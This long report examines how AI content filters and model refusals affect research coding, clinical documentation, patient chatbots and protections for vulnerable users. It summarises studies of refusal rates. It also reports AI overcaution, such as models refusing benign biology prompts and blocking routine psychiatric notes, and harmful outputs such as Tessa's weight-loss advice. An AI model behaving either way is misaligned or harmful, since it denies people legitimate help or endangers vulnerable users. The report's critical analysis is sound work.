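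Models can also label text as milder than people do. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models label 280 tweets about abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, but two of the models labelled only 43.9% that way and the third, Zephyr, 27.9%, partly because they labelled too many tweets as neutral. Adding language about safety and fairness to the instructions lowered one model's figure further, to 37.1%. The models differ in too many ways for the study to establish that safety training caused the errors, and all three are old and small, but a study that relied on any of them would have understated the opposition to abortion in these tweets.

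A correct total can hide such errors. In a set of tweets of which 43% were hate speech, Zephyr also labelled exactly 43% as hateful. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly labelled 23.9% of the others as hateful, and the two errors happened to cancel out. They might not cancel out in a comparison of two groups.

### When an automated judge declines

Researchers often use one model to grade another's replies, since grading thousands by hand is slow. The grading model has to read the offensive prompt and the possibly harmful reply, so it may refuse to grade the reply.

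In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how much Gemini and ChatGPT moderated their answers to 100 sensitive statements. They wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the judges of moderation, but Gemini blocked every attempt, citing safety. They used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

A study that has to replace its judge model could easily get a different result. When judging which of two ChatGPT replies was more moderated, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 47% of the time and Claude only 14%. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, who discussed each case together, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard.

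A judge model whose filter blocks only the most harmful replies makes the system under test look safer than it is, and this is harder to notice than a judge that blocks everything. If 20 of 100 replies are harmful and the judge declines to rate 10 of those 20, the measured rate is 10 out of 90, or 11% instead of 20%. It is safest to assume that unrated replies are harmful until a person has read them.

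### Biological research and the choice of model

How many of a study's requests are refused can depend almost entirely on the model. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task for different proteins. Benign prompts were about ordinary human proteins, borderline ones were about proteins from dangerous microbes, and dual-use ones were about toxins and the most tightly controlled organisms. The table shows the refusal rates of seven of the models.

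| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

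A model with a high overall refusal rate may still be poor at recognising danger. Kimi refused nearly everything, so its refusal rate for dual-use prompts was only 3.8 percentage points higher than for benign ones. For Grok the difference was 78.7 points. The researchers treat this difference as a measure of good judgement, which is reasonable but debatable, because the dual-use prompts also described legitimate research and refusing was not always right. On 15 separate prompts that any model ought to refuse, Llama refused about 1% of the time. A scientist who picks a model only because it never refuses may be picking one with almost no safeguards.

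These refusals matter most in automated work, where a model carries out a series of steps and a refusal at any step ends the run. If each of five steps had an independent 10% chance of refusal, only 59% of runs would finish. A model that accepts one step is probably more likely to accept the next, so the actual share could be higher.

Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. Several of the models they tested now have successors, and refusal rates can change between versions. In one of their comparisons, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 77% with Opus 4.7, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. A team that switched versions halfway through a project could have had prompts refused that the earlier version accepted.

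### Remedies and what they cost

If a separate filter causes the losses, the institution can ask the provider to relax it, although few Azure customers can currently apply to have theirs turned off. The request is worth making for a large archive of assault interviews, but Huang and colleagues had only three blocked notes, which they could have read faster than they could have completed an application.

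Running a downloaded model locally removes the provider's filter but not the model's own refusals. Zhu and colleagues ran both Llama models on university servers, so the 44% came from the models' training alone. *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a comparison of moderation across languages and countries, found that DeepSeek's rate of partial or evasive answers was about 15% higher when the researchers ran it locally than through its API. Local models also need enough graphics memory. The two Llama models, which are very small by current standards, took about 6 and 34 gigabytes.

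Researchers can also reword the instructions, as long as the new wording describes the task truthfully. Pipal and colleagues tried four versions, and every one that reduced refusals also made the remaining labels less accurate. This would be expected if a model refuses mainly when its classification is uncertain.

Some teams send refused records to a second model. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), each model makes its own pattern of errors, so the results depend on which model was used. The problem is worse when the second model handles only the refused records. For example, if it tends to over-report injuries, the change of model alone will make the violent interviews seem to contain more injuries than the rest. Each additional provider also receives participants' data.

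Logging refusals is the easiest step, and every study can do it. A useful log records the exact model version, the date, the filter settings, whether the team used an app or an API, and what happened to each record, including blocks, refusals, answers of "Unknown" and replies that stop partway. Very short replies are also worth checking, since *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se* found that moderated responses were about half the usual length. The date matters because companies change their rules without telling researchers. For this reason, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system to track refusals over time. Their paper, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, shows that DeepSeek gave different responses in February and April 2025 to a request to repeat information from Wikipedia's page on Taiwan.

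Pipal and colleagues suggest that papers report three figures: the share of records that received a label, the share of those labels that were right, and the product of the two. For Haiku these were 50.5%, 89.3% and 45.1%. A study of violence should also break the first figure down by group, as far as the missing labels allow, because an overall coverage of 80% could mean 95% in one group and 56% in another. These numbers are best placed next to the main result. Huang and colleagues reported their three blocked notes in the methods section. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also removed a small number of refusals, put the details in an appendix, where fewer people will look.

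Only human coding of the refused records recovers what the filter removed, but it is slow. Zhu and colleagues' coders spent a total of 35 hours on 21 interviews, and at that rate the 41 refused transcripts in the earlier example would take 68 hours. A large study could instead code a random sample of the refused records and apply the result to all of them. If people read 20 of the 41 and found violence in 17, the team would estimate that about 35 of the 41 mention it, which brings the estimated prevalence back to 40%.

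People should also code some of the records the model accepted. If they code only the ones it refused, any difference between human and machine labelling will look like a difference between violent and non-violent interviews. Kotte recommends checking a model against a human-coded sample before using it on the full data set, and comparing errors in both directions. The same sample can be used to measure how human and machine labelling differ.

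### Participants who answer to an AI interviewer

Researchers can still read a transcript later if a filter refuses to process it, but when a filter interrupts a participant mid-answer, the rest of the answer is lost and the interruption may also hurt the participant.

A team can check beforehand whether an interruption is likely by writing invented answers that cover the worst things participants might plausibly say and running them through the finished AI interviewer with its filters on. If the interviewer stops, the team should fix the problem or use a human interviewer. Even if the test finds no problems, the team should tell participants at the start that the software might stop, that this would not be their fault, and how to reach a named person straight away.

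Some researchers will reasonably decide against using an AI interviewer. In *Between promise and caution*, Sankey gives the reasons of a master's student planning up to 20 interviews with people who have heart disease. A text-based tool would exclude people who lack a suitable device or struggle to write, and it would miss body language. Participants might not trust it with private matters, and the company behind it might reuse what they said. The student did think AI could be useful for testing his questions before the interviews. This was one small project, but the arguments about trust and exclusion would apply even more strongly to a study of abuse.

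Another way to protect participants is to avoid asking them to relive painful experiences. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested how well chatbots advise people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to control them. They took questions from published research and public forums, because having survivors discuss their own situations with a chatbot might have retraumatised them. Experts judged the replies. Later, 114 survivors each rated five question-and-answer pairs on how confident they would feel following the advice and how hard it would be to follow.

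This design was less realistic because the tools answered only single questions, so the study could not show what happens when a frightened person keeps talking. The design also did not prevent all distress, since the survivors still read about abuse like their own, and many wrote about the fear or panic that such situations bring. The tradeoff was still sensible for a first test, given that the tools left out important safety warnings in 60% of their replies.

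### Researchers who read what the model refused

The material can also harm coders. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the emotional burden of reading traumatic accounts, and the Korean team that graded suicide posts kept its test set small partly because the work was stressful for the clinicians. A model could spare people from reading the worst passages hundreds of times, which is one of the better arguments for using one.

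Filters undermine that benefit. A research assistant who codes the refused transcripts reads far fewer than before, but in the earlier example 85% of them mention violence, compared with 40% of all the transcripts. The most graphic accounts are probably over-represented even among the refused transcripts that mention violence.

Mixing refused transcripts with accepted ones would make each day's reading less relentless and supply the comparison sample the study needs. It would also keep coders from knowing which transcripts the model refused, which might otherwise influence their labels. However, coders would spend more hours reading in total. Teams can also divide the refused records among several people, limit how many anyone reads in a day, and let coders pass on subjects too close to their own lives. None of the studies described here tested whether such measures work, so the case for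 them rests on common sense.

### What ethics boards and protocols need to cover

Researchers need approval from an ethics board before they collect data from people, and the board may set conditions on consent and confidentiality, which vary between countries and institutions. In the firearm study, a board had approved the original interviews. The men volunteered, spoke in a private room and received $50 per interview. The team replaced their names with pseudonyms, kept the key in a password-protected folder, and did not release the transcripts. In the hospital study, the board waived the need for consent, so the patients had no say in whether a model processed their notes.

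Neither arrangement settles every question about using a language model. The men gave their interviews between 2013 and 2015, when nobody could have asked them about such models. A board can reasonably ask whether their consent covers this use, and whether the answer changes if the data leave the university. Zhu and colleagues kept the transcripts on university servers, which makes their case easier to decide.

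Approval for one service does not extend to others. A researcher whose approved tool blocks a transcript may be tempted to paste it into a consumer chatbot, which would send a survivor's account to a company that neither the board nor the participant had agreed to. The protocol should therefore list the permitted tools and specify how to handle a blocked record, including who may read it. Refusal logs need the same protection as the transcripts, because they can contain the same text.

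The protocol should also specify, before anyone sees the results, how the analysis will treat missing labels. A team that decides afterwards could drop the records the model refused to label or code them by hand, depending on which suits its hypothesis. For studies with an AI interviewer, the protocol must name a person who will step in if a participant becomes distressed or discloses a danger, and that person must be available whenever interviews take place. If participants can log on at night, someone must be on duty then, and the simplest solution may be to close the interview overnight.

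## Filters in clinical and patient-facing tools

A doctor can see when an AI scribe's visit note is incomplete and finish it by hand. Patients may not know what is missing from an incomplete answer about a medicine, and someone who tells a mental health chatbot about suicidal thoughts may be in no state to judge the reply.

When an AI tool drafts text for a doctor, the doctor knows the patient and checks the draft before signing it. A description of self-harm in that draft endangers nobody, so the main risk from a filter is that it blocks too much, and the doctor is less likely to notice a missing sentence than a wrong one. A patient looking something up doesn't already know the answer and has no clinician to check it, so they need accurate information and a clear warning if the problem is urgent. The user of a mental health tool usually has no clinician present either. The company may review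 some conversations later, which can improve the product but comes too late to help that user.

### Clinical notes that filters block

In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) describes a dictation tool that worked well for doctors until his company extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists. Azure's filter then blocked routine entries such as "no self-injury intentions". The company had already relaxed the filter as far as it could, and it asked for an exemption.

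A Microsoft moderator agreed that the filter can wrongly treat such phrases as unsafe. The moderator said Microsoft does not support removing self-harm protection from general-purpose services but considers narrow exceptions for clinical systems. For these exceptions, it typically looks for a signed privacy agreement, verified clinician identities, audit logs and patient consent.

A month later, another developer reported a similar problem with a tool that uses GPT-5 mini to draft visit notes. According to *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case* (Elhanafy, 2025), the tool sometimes stops before finishing when a patient mentions violence or self-harm, even with the self-harm filter at its least strict setting. An AI wrote the only reply to the post.

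Forum posts cannot show how often this happens, but two hospital research teams with no remedy to sell had similar trouble. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, used GPT-4 on Azure to summarise patients' stays at a group of five London hospitals. The default filter blocked prompts containing language it classed as violent, so the team replaced it with a custom configuration.

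The London team then asked junior doctors whether they would sign the summaries for nine test patients. The doctors would have signed three as they stood and five with minor changes, and they rejected one. Nine summaries are too few to establish that the tool is safe, but asking doctors whether they would sign suits this use much better than a violence filter does, because the danger is an error such as the wrong medicine rather than an accurate record of a stabbing.

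In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, the other team (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) used a GPT-5 model as a safety monitor to look for danger in whole conversations between users and therapy chatbots. They had to replace Azure's default filter so that the monitor could process these conversations. In 100 conversations written by clinicians, the monitor found every user who showed thoughts of self-harm, but only 74% of the cases in which the chatbot had handled such thoughts badly.

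Evidence on forensic and abuse reports comes mostly from a vendor. In *Why is my sensitive content getting blocked?*, a help page for the clinical assistant BastionGPT, Spencer acknowledges that reports on sexual misconduct, child protection or graphic injuries sometimes end early or fail. Spencer attributes this to safeguards in the underlying models that BastionGPT cannot fully remove. The admission is believable because BastionGPT's maker advertises the tool as less restrictive than its competitors and has no reason to exaggerate its failures, but the page gives no figures.

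There is even less evidence on sexual-health notes, and no published study seems to have counted how many real notes filters block. The closest available figure comes from Huang and colleagues, who lost three of 200 emergency notes to filtering, but they had chosen notes that mentioned prison or arrest, not sex or abuse.

Chatbots can also refuse clinicians' images. *An Exploratory Study* tested four chatbots available in May 2025 on 16 urological images. Gemini declined all 16 and Copilot declined four, while ChatGPT and Grok answered every time. The researchers attribute the refusals to content moderation, but a general rule against interpreting medical scans would have produced the same result.

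Current models themselves rarely refuse clinical questions. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), Claude Fable 5 refused three (0.5%), and the other 18 refused none. Opus mostly refused questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about their patients, even though clinicians have the best reason to ask. Still, with rates this low, a hospital whose notes keep failing should check the separate filter before considering a change of model.

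The hospital can also test the finished tool on a few hundred old psychiatric and safeguarding notes, within its own privacy rules, and count the failures. Until it fixes them, clinicians need a way to write the blocked notes by hand. They should not soften a patient's words to get past the filter, because the exact words may later be evidence.

### When patients ask about drugs and sex

Models seldom refuse ordinary medical questions from patients either. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. About 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, so the chance of a refusal can depend on the patient's language even when the overall rate is tiny.

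Refusals are more of a problem with stigmatised subjects. In July 2025, Choo, Smith and colleagues asked four models 12 questions on behalf of people who inject drugs (*Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, 2026). Harm reduction aims to make drug use less dangerous for people who are not going to stop. The questions covered common problems, equipment that helps prevent infections, and where to get help in Victoria, Australia. The researchers, who included addiction specialists, scored the answers against advice from established services.

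| Model | General information | Common problems | Local services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 89% | 83% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Llama version) | 11% | 50% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 4 | 7% | 29% | 25% | 18% |

The two low-scoring models declined to answer the central question, which was how to use the protective equipment. They also did badly on questions about local services, where a full answer carries little risk of harm. For people in regional towns, Llama suggested services in Melbourne, and DeepSeek suggested none.

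DeepSeek also told the user that the equipment was "highly discouraged due to significant health risks", the opposite of the specialists' advice. A person who believed this might inject without it. The reply sounds cautious, and a filter that checks for encouragement of drug use would probably approve it. ChatGPT answered everything, but some of its practical advice was also wrong.

The study is small, and the two researchers who scored the answers knew which model had written each one. Nobody asked the models follow-up questions. The DeepSeek model was a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained, so both low-scoring models came from the same family. The result is therefore weak evidence about DeepSeek's own app. The models are also old, but the specialists' scoring sheet would work on new ones, and a drug service could use it before recommending a chatbot to clients.

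A health service can also limit a chatbot to approved material. In 2024, Latt, Aung and colleagues built two GPT-3.5 chatbots for a Melbourne clinic, using the same instructions and medical guidelines for both (*Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, 2025). They restricted one to answers found in that material. It could not answer 24 of the 192 questions that callers had asked and nurses had answered correctly. This restriction limited the chatbot's scope rather than filtering harmful content, but like a filter, it left some questions unanswered.

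Reviewers rated 97.9% of the restricted chatbot's replies safe and 69.3% correct, compared with 96.4% and 85.2% for the other chatbot. The published percentages imply that every rating of the 24 unanswered questions counted as safe but incorrect. Leaving a question unanswered avoids giving dangerous advice, but a user with symptoms of an infection is safe only if they then ask someone else, and some people use a chatbot because they are too embarrassed to do that.

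*Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested an output filter on chatbots that help patients prepare for a colonoscopy. A second model checked each reply and replaced any it judged wrong with advice to contact the clinic. This cut Mistral Large's error rate from 31.9% to 10.8%, but o3's only from 6.5% to 5.2%. The filter removed only one harmful error from each of o3 and GPT-4.1. The researchers did not penalise it for replacing correct answers, so these figures overstate its benefit. They concluded that it missed too many harmful errors to be a practical safeguard.

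### Disclaimers and urgency

Most chatbots deal with medical risk by telling the user to see a professional. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues tested whether this advice becomes stronger when the problem is more urgent (*Disclaimers and referral patterns for medical advice across urgency levels*). They gave 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. Two people had rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. GPT-4o then graded the 908 replies on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a professional.

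All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent questions, but 97% of all replies told the user to consult a professional. Only 27 replies did not, so even if all 27 answered low-urgency questions, the models referred users in at least 91% of low-urgency replies. Being told to see a doctor therefore tells a patient almost nothing about urgency. The strength of the advice is more informative, but a patient who has seen only one reply has nothing to compare it with.

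Between 88% and 89% of replies from GPT-4o, Claude and Grok contained an explicit or urgent referral, compared with 74% from DeepSeek. We don't know how many of these patients needed a doctor, so we cannot tell whether DeepSeek made too few referrals or the others made too many. GPT-4o graded the replies, including its own, and its grades agreed only moderately with people's on some comparisons.

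A reply can include a disclaimer and still give unsafe advice. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) describes models answering questions linked to eating disorders with a warning or a recommendation to see a specialist, then giving dietary advice that is often unsafe for the person asking. None of the models tested refused consistently in risky situations. A checker that only searches for a referral would pass unsafe replies that include one.

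### The ChatGPT Health banner

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it with invented cases for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Among other things, they looked for a "Help is available" banner linking to the 988 crisis line.

The researchers invented seven patients with suicidal thoughts and described each twice, once with medical findings such as normal blood tests and once without. Each of the 14 descriptions had 16 versions that varied details such as race, sex and access to care, producing 224 replies in total. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions and in none of the 160 replies to the other ten.

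One patient was a 27-year-old man with a specific suicide method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when his message described only his thoughts and symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which do not make a suicidal person safer. The rest of the case was the same, so the added results almost certainly caused the difference. The study cannot explain how, but the results may have made the message look more like a routine medical question.

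Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the banner appeared less reliably for patients who had a method in mind than for one who did not. Three patients with active suicidal thoughts had a method in mind, and only one of their six descriptions triggered the banner. This finding is worrying but rests on very few cases, and the comparison of test results is much stronger evidence.

In all 32 replies to the 27-year-old, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which was acceptable under the researchers' own standard. But when the banner was missing, he did not get its direct link to someone he could call that night.

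According to DHInsights, OpenAI welcomed the research but objected that people are meant to use the product over several messages, adding details as they go. The study's other main finding was that the tool recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 replies to emergencies. The objection is fair there, since a follow-up question might have changed the advice. Those 64 replies also concerned just two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors were about asthma. The objection is a weaker defence of the banner, because a person who has already mentioned suicide should not have to say more to get a phone number, and some will close the chat before they do.

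The results cover three days in January and a version based on GPT-5 mini, so OpenAI may well have fixed the banner since. Later tests of other chatbots still found gaps in the text of crisis replies. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, published in September 2026, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 replies to crisis cases, Gemini in eight and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in four. Requiring a complete response is a stricter test than checking whether a banner appears, and an incomplete reply may still have been useful. A banner could supply a phone number missing from the reply, but it could not make up for a failure to ask whether the person is safe.

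### Pictures and videos about health

Image generators need filters for a different kind of harm, because a picture can make a dangerous habit look attractive without stating anything false. For *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images*, Chu, Modi and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten image generators 100 requests in May 2025 for pictures that would promote sunbeds, vaping, smoking by teenagers or drinking during pregnancy, or insult overweight people. Two reviewers judged whether each picture conflicted with public health guidance and agreed 97% of the time.

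Of the 1,000 requests, 521 produced a harmful picture. The rate ranged from 0% for ChatGPT to 98% for Reve, with Adobe Firefly at 9%, Meta AI at 21%, Gemini at 64% and Midjourney at 65%. Requests about vaping produced harmful pictures most often (64%), and those about drinking in pregnancy least often (43%).

The researchers also removed the harmful part of each request, leaving a request for something like a plain picture of a person. ChatGPT produced all 100 of these harmless pictures, so its perfect score on the original requests did not come from refusing everything. Recraft failed to produce 16 of the harmless pictures but made harmful ones in response to 53 of the original requests. It made more errors of both kinds than ChatGPT, and making its filter stricter or looser could not fix both.

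The harmless requests were easy, however. The study did not test whether ChatGPT would allow a request for a picture of teenagers smoking for a health department's anti-smoking campaign. If it refused, users would often have trouble finding out why, because 206 of the 364 refusals gave no explanation.

A company's safeguards can also differ between its products. In June 2025, Chu and colleagues gave 50 similar requests to each of two video generators. OpenAI's Sora produced harmful videos for 52% of them, including all ten about teenage smoking, although OpenAI's image generator had refused all the equivalent requests a month earlier. Google's Flow produced harmful videos for 30%. These generators have changed a lot since, but a clinic can't assume that a company's video tool has the same safeguards as its chatbot.

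### Tessa

A tool built for a particular illness can still give users wrong advice. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers had written its replies in advance as part of a prevention programme, and the company Cass ran it. In spring 2023 NEDA announced that it would close its human helpline, but it planned to keep Tessa.

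In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published replies in which Tessa had advised her on losing weight. NEDA took the chatbot down within days. National Public Radio reported that Cass had added generative AI features to its system and that NEDA denied knowing about or approving the change.

A general filter would have found little to flag in Tessa's advice, because the same advice appears in thousands of ordinary diet articles. It was dangerous because of who was asking. Designers could have allowed for that, since everyone who used Tessa had come to an eating disorder charity. Another problem, raised by the dispute between NEDA and Cass, is that a supplier can change a product after a charity or clinic has tested it. A contract can require the supplier to announce such changes.

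### The Woebot trial

Woebot Health tested a more tightly controlled design a few months later. In October 2023 Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, randomly assigned 160 adults to two versions of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. For two weeks, 79 of them used a version with prewritten replies and 81 used one in which a language model wrote some of the replies. In the second version, each message went through these checks:

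1. A classifier looked for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of that kind. If it found one, the program did not send the message to the language model and offered the user a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier checked that the message was on topic. If it was gibberish, an unrelated question or an attempt to change the program's instructions, Woebot steered the user back to the exercise.
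3. The program sent the message to the model with fixed rules, including not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words.
4. Azure's content filter checked both the prompt and the reply.
5. The program checked that the reply had the right format and contained no banned words, and only then displayed it.

The order in which filters run affects what a person in danger sees. Woebot's own classifier ran before anything reached Azure, so that person would get helplines instead of an error. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes a newer assistant for older adults in which Azure's filter blocks high-risk messages before they reach the application. The application has its own instructions for responding to sensitive messages, but it may never receive the most serious ones. The researchers did not evaluate how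 well either layer worked.

After the Woebot trial, the team reviewed all 2,207 of the language model's replies. None contained medical advice, a diagnosis, offensive language or an answer to an off-topic question. No serious or product-related adverse events occurred. Users confirmed that the generative version had interpreted their problem correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the prewritten version.

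Zero failures in 2,207 replies is a good result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 740, even if the replies were independent. The review also covered only those four rules. When one user wrote only that they were "hungover", Woebot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The reply passed, although the team recorded it as undesirable.

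A review of the model's replies also cannot measure how often the first classifier missed someone in danger, since a reply to a suicidal user can obey all four rules. The trial had little chance of testing this anyway, because it excluded people with a suicide plan or intent and people who had attempted suicide in the past year. All the authors worked for Woebot Health, and the study team graded its own product. The trial is reasonable evidence that these checks can keep a model within narrow limits for two weeks, but it doesn't show how well they work for users in crisis.

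### 20,000 conversations with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* (January 2026) examined real conversations with Ash, whoever the users were, so it covers the people that the Woebot trial left out. It was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, and four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to respond to suicide and self-harm. Separately, a fast classifier flags possible risk in the user's messages, and a slower language model checks the flag. If that model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources, and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

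To find cases the classifier had missed, the researchers had another language model check 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, four times each. Clinicians reviewed the sessions this model flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checking model | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
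| Confirmed by clinicians as missed cases | 45 | 35 |
| Missed cases with no crisis resources from Ash | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 real cases, but Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. In one, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In another, the user wrote after the conversation that the urge to self-harm had gone. Both would count as failures if the only measure were whether Ash gave a hotline number.

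These figures support using two safeguards. Among the sessions that the checking model flagged, the classifier alone caught at most 456 of 536 real cases (85%). One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed the coded messages, but Ash recognised their meaning from the user's earlier explanation and offered crisis resources.

The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged sessions. But clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of those sessions, and leaving them out raises the rate to about 0.56%. The researchers acknowledge that the true rate could be higher, because clinicians never saw cases that both the classifier and the checking model missed. The perfect result in December is also less impressive than it looks, because that search was less likely to find subtle cases. In September, a session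 was sent for review if one of four runs flagged it, but in December it took three.

The study also tested Ash's model, without the banner, on published sets of dangerous prompts. The model gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, while three GPT-5 models did so for between 12% and 44%. The GPT models had no instructions for mental health work, so this comparison favours Ash. Ash still gave harmful answers to 8.4% of the prompts about eating disorders.

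Ash also directly answered only 5% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. A tool that avoids nearly every question will also avoid the dangerous ones, which weakens the paper's claim that Ash's directness is well matched to risk. Such avoidance may be acceptable in an app for talking about feelings, where few people want statistics, but it would be a serious fault in a tool meant to inform patients.

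### What regulators expect

The rules for these products depend largely on what their makers claim they are for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Woebot's trial version was an investigational device. The FDA had not cleared it, and the company could use it only in an approved study.

Software that only provides information can fall outside those rules. Gizmodo reported that FDA commissioner Marty Makary told Fox Business in early 2026 that some devices and software can provide health information without FDA regulation. As a result, a general chatbot may face fewer checks than a small therapy app, even though far more people in distress use the chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do.

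For products that count as devices, the FDA expects makers to identify foreseeable dangers, supply evidence that they have controlled those dangers, and report deaths and serious injuries. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed how this should apply to generative AI for mental health, including what evidence to require before sale and how to monitor products afterwards. The FDA had not then authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The committee only gives advice, and the FDA does not seem to have set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate for crisis filters.

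The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency takes a similar approach. Under its February 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on both its purpose and what its software does. A chatbot sold to treat depression would probably count, while a page of general advice would not. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices sold in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents. Laws on companion chatbots are separate and can apply to products that are not medical devices.

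Incident reports reveal under-blocking better than over-blocking, because over-blocking seldom causes an injury that anyone can trace to the product. A regulator that wanted to know about over-blocking would have to ask makers to measure it before sale, using real clinical notes and ordinary patient questions as well as simulated crises.

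## Safeguards for vulnerable users

A reply that is safe for most people can harm someone who is 13, recovering from an eating disorder or developing psychosis. Companies have started to give some vulnerable users different settings, so they have to decide who counts as vulnerable and how to identify them.

### Vulnerability as a group and as a state

One approach defines vulnerability as belonging to a fixed group, such as minors or people with a psychiatric diagnosis, so a company can choose the settings before the person types anything. Another defines it as a temporary state, such as a suicidal crisis or an episode of psychosis, which the system has to detect from the conversation.

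Rules that protect particular groups miss people like Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had confided for months in ChatGPT, which played a therapist named Harry. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know that she was suicidal, so her therapist could not have recorded the danger. Safeguards for minors would not have applied to her either. Group rules also cover many people who do not need protection at the time, such as a 17-year-old who wants help with algebra.

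A system that looks only for signs of temporary distress misses vulnerable people who seem calm. A man who recovered from anorexia last year may ask an ordinary question about calories and get a standard answer that is bad for him, much as Tessa's users did. Someone who is becoming manic may feel better than ever and mention no distress. The right response also depends on the user's circumstances. Messaging a parent would help many teenagers in danger, but it could put a teenager with a violent parent in more danger.

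### Finding out who is a minor

The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 popular chatbots. Thirteen set a minimum age of 18, but only nine of the 25 had a standard process for checking age, and entering a date of birth counted as such a process.

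Since January 2026, OpenAI has also used a model to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. The prediction is based on the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day it is active, what the person writes about, and how they write. An adult whom the model wrongly classifies as a teenager can leave the teen settings by proving their age to an outside identity-checking company.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by a US advocacy group for children, describes a test of this system. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young adolescents. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as middle-school homework and starting puberty. In some prompts they said they were 13, and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, but the system did not move any of the accounts to the teen settings.

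In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it deliberately relies on several signals to estimate a user's age and can take up to two weeks to do so. Meanwhile, it gives users some extra protection, though less than teenagers get. A single statement of age is weak evidence, since a teacher might paste in a pupil's message. The test ended a week before OpenAI's two-week limit, so it does not show that the prediction never works, but it does show that a 13-year-old who lies about their age can use an adult account for a week.

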